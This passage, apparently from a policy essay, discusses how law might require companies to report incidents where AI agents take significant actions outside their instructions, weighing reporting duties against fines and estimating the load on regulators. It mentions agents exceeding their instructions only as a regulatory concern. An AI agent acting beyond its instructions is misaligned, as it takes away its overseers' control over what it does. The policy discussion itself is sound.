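The damage clearly exceeds the threshold, but whether the risk is "material" is a matter of judgement, as it would be in the EU.

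Broad wording is much easier to defend for a duty to report than for a fine, because an unnecessary report takes a company a few days' work, while an unjustified fine could cost it hundreds of millions of euros. A legislature could therefore require companies to report any significant action an agent takes outside its instructions, but penalize them only for late reports, false statements and clearly defined failures.

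Incident reports would be unlikely to overwhelm the authorities. Even the Mitiga executive's estimate of more than 80 cases between July and October 2026 comes to only about 20 a month, which 36 people could read. Near misses would be far more numerous, so a quarterly summary of them might be more sensible than individual reports.
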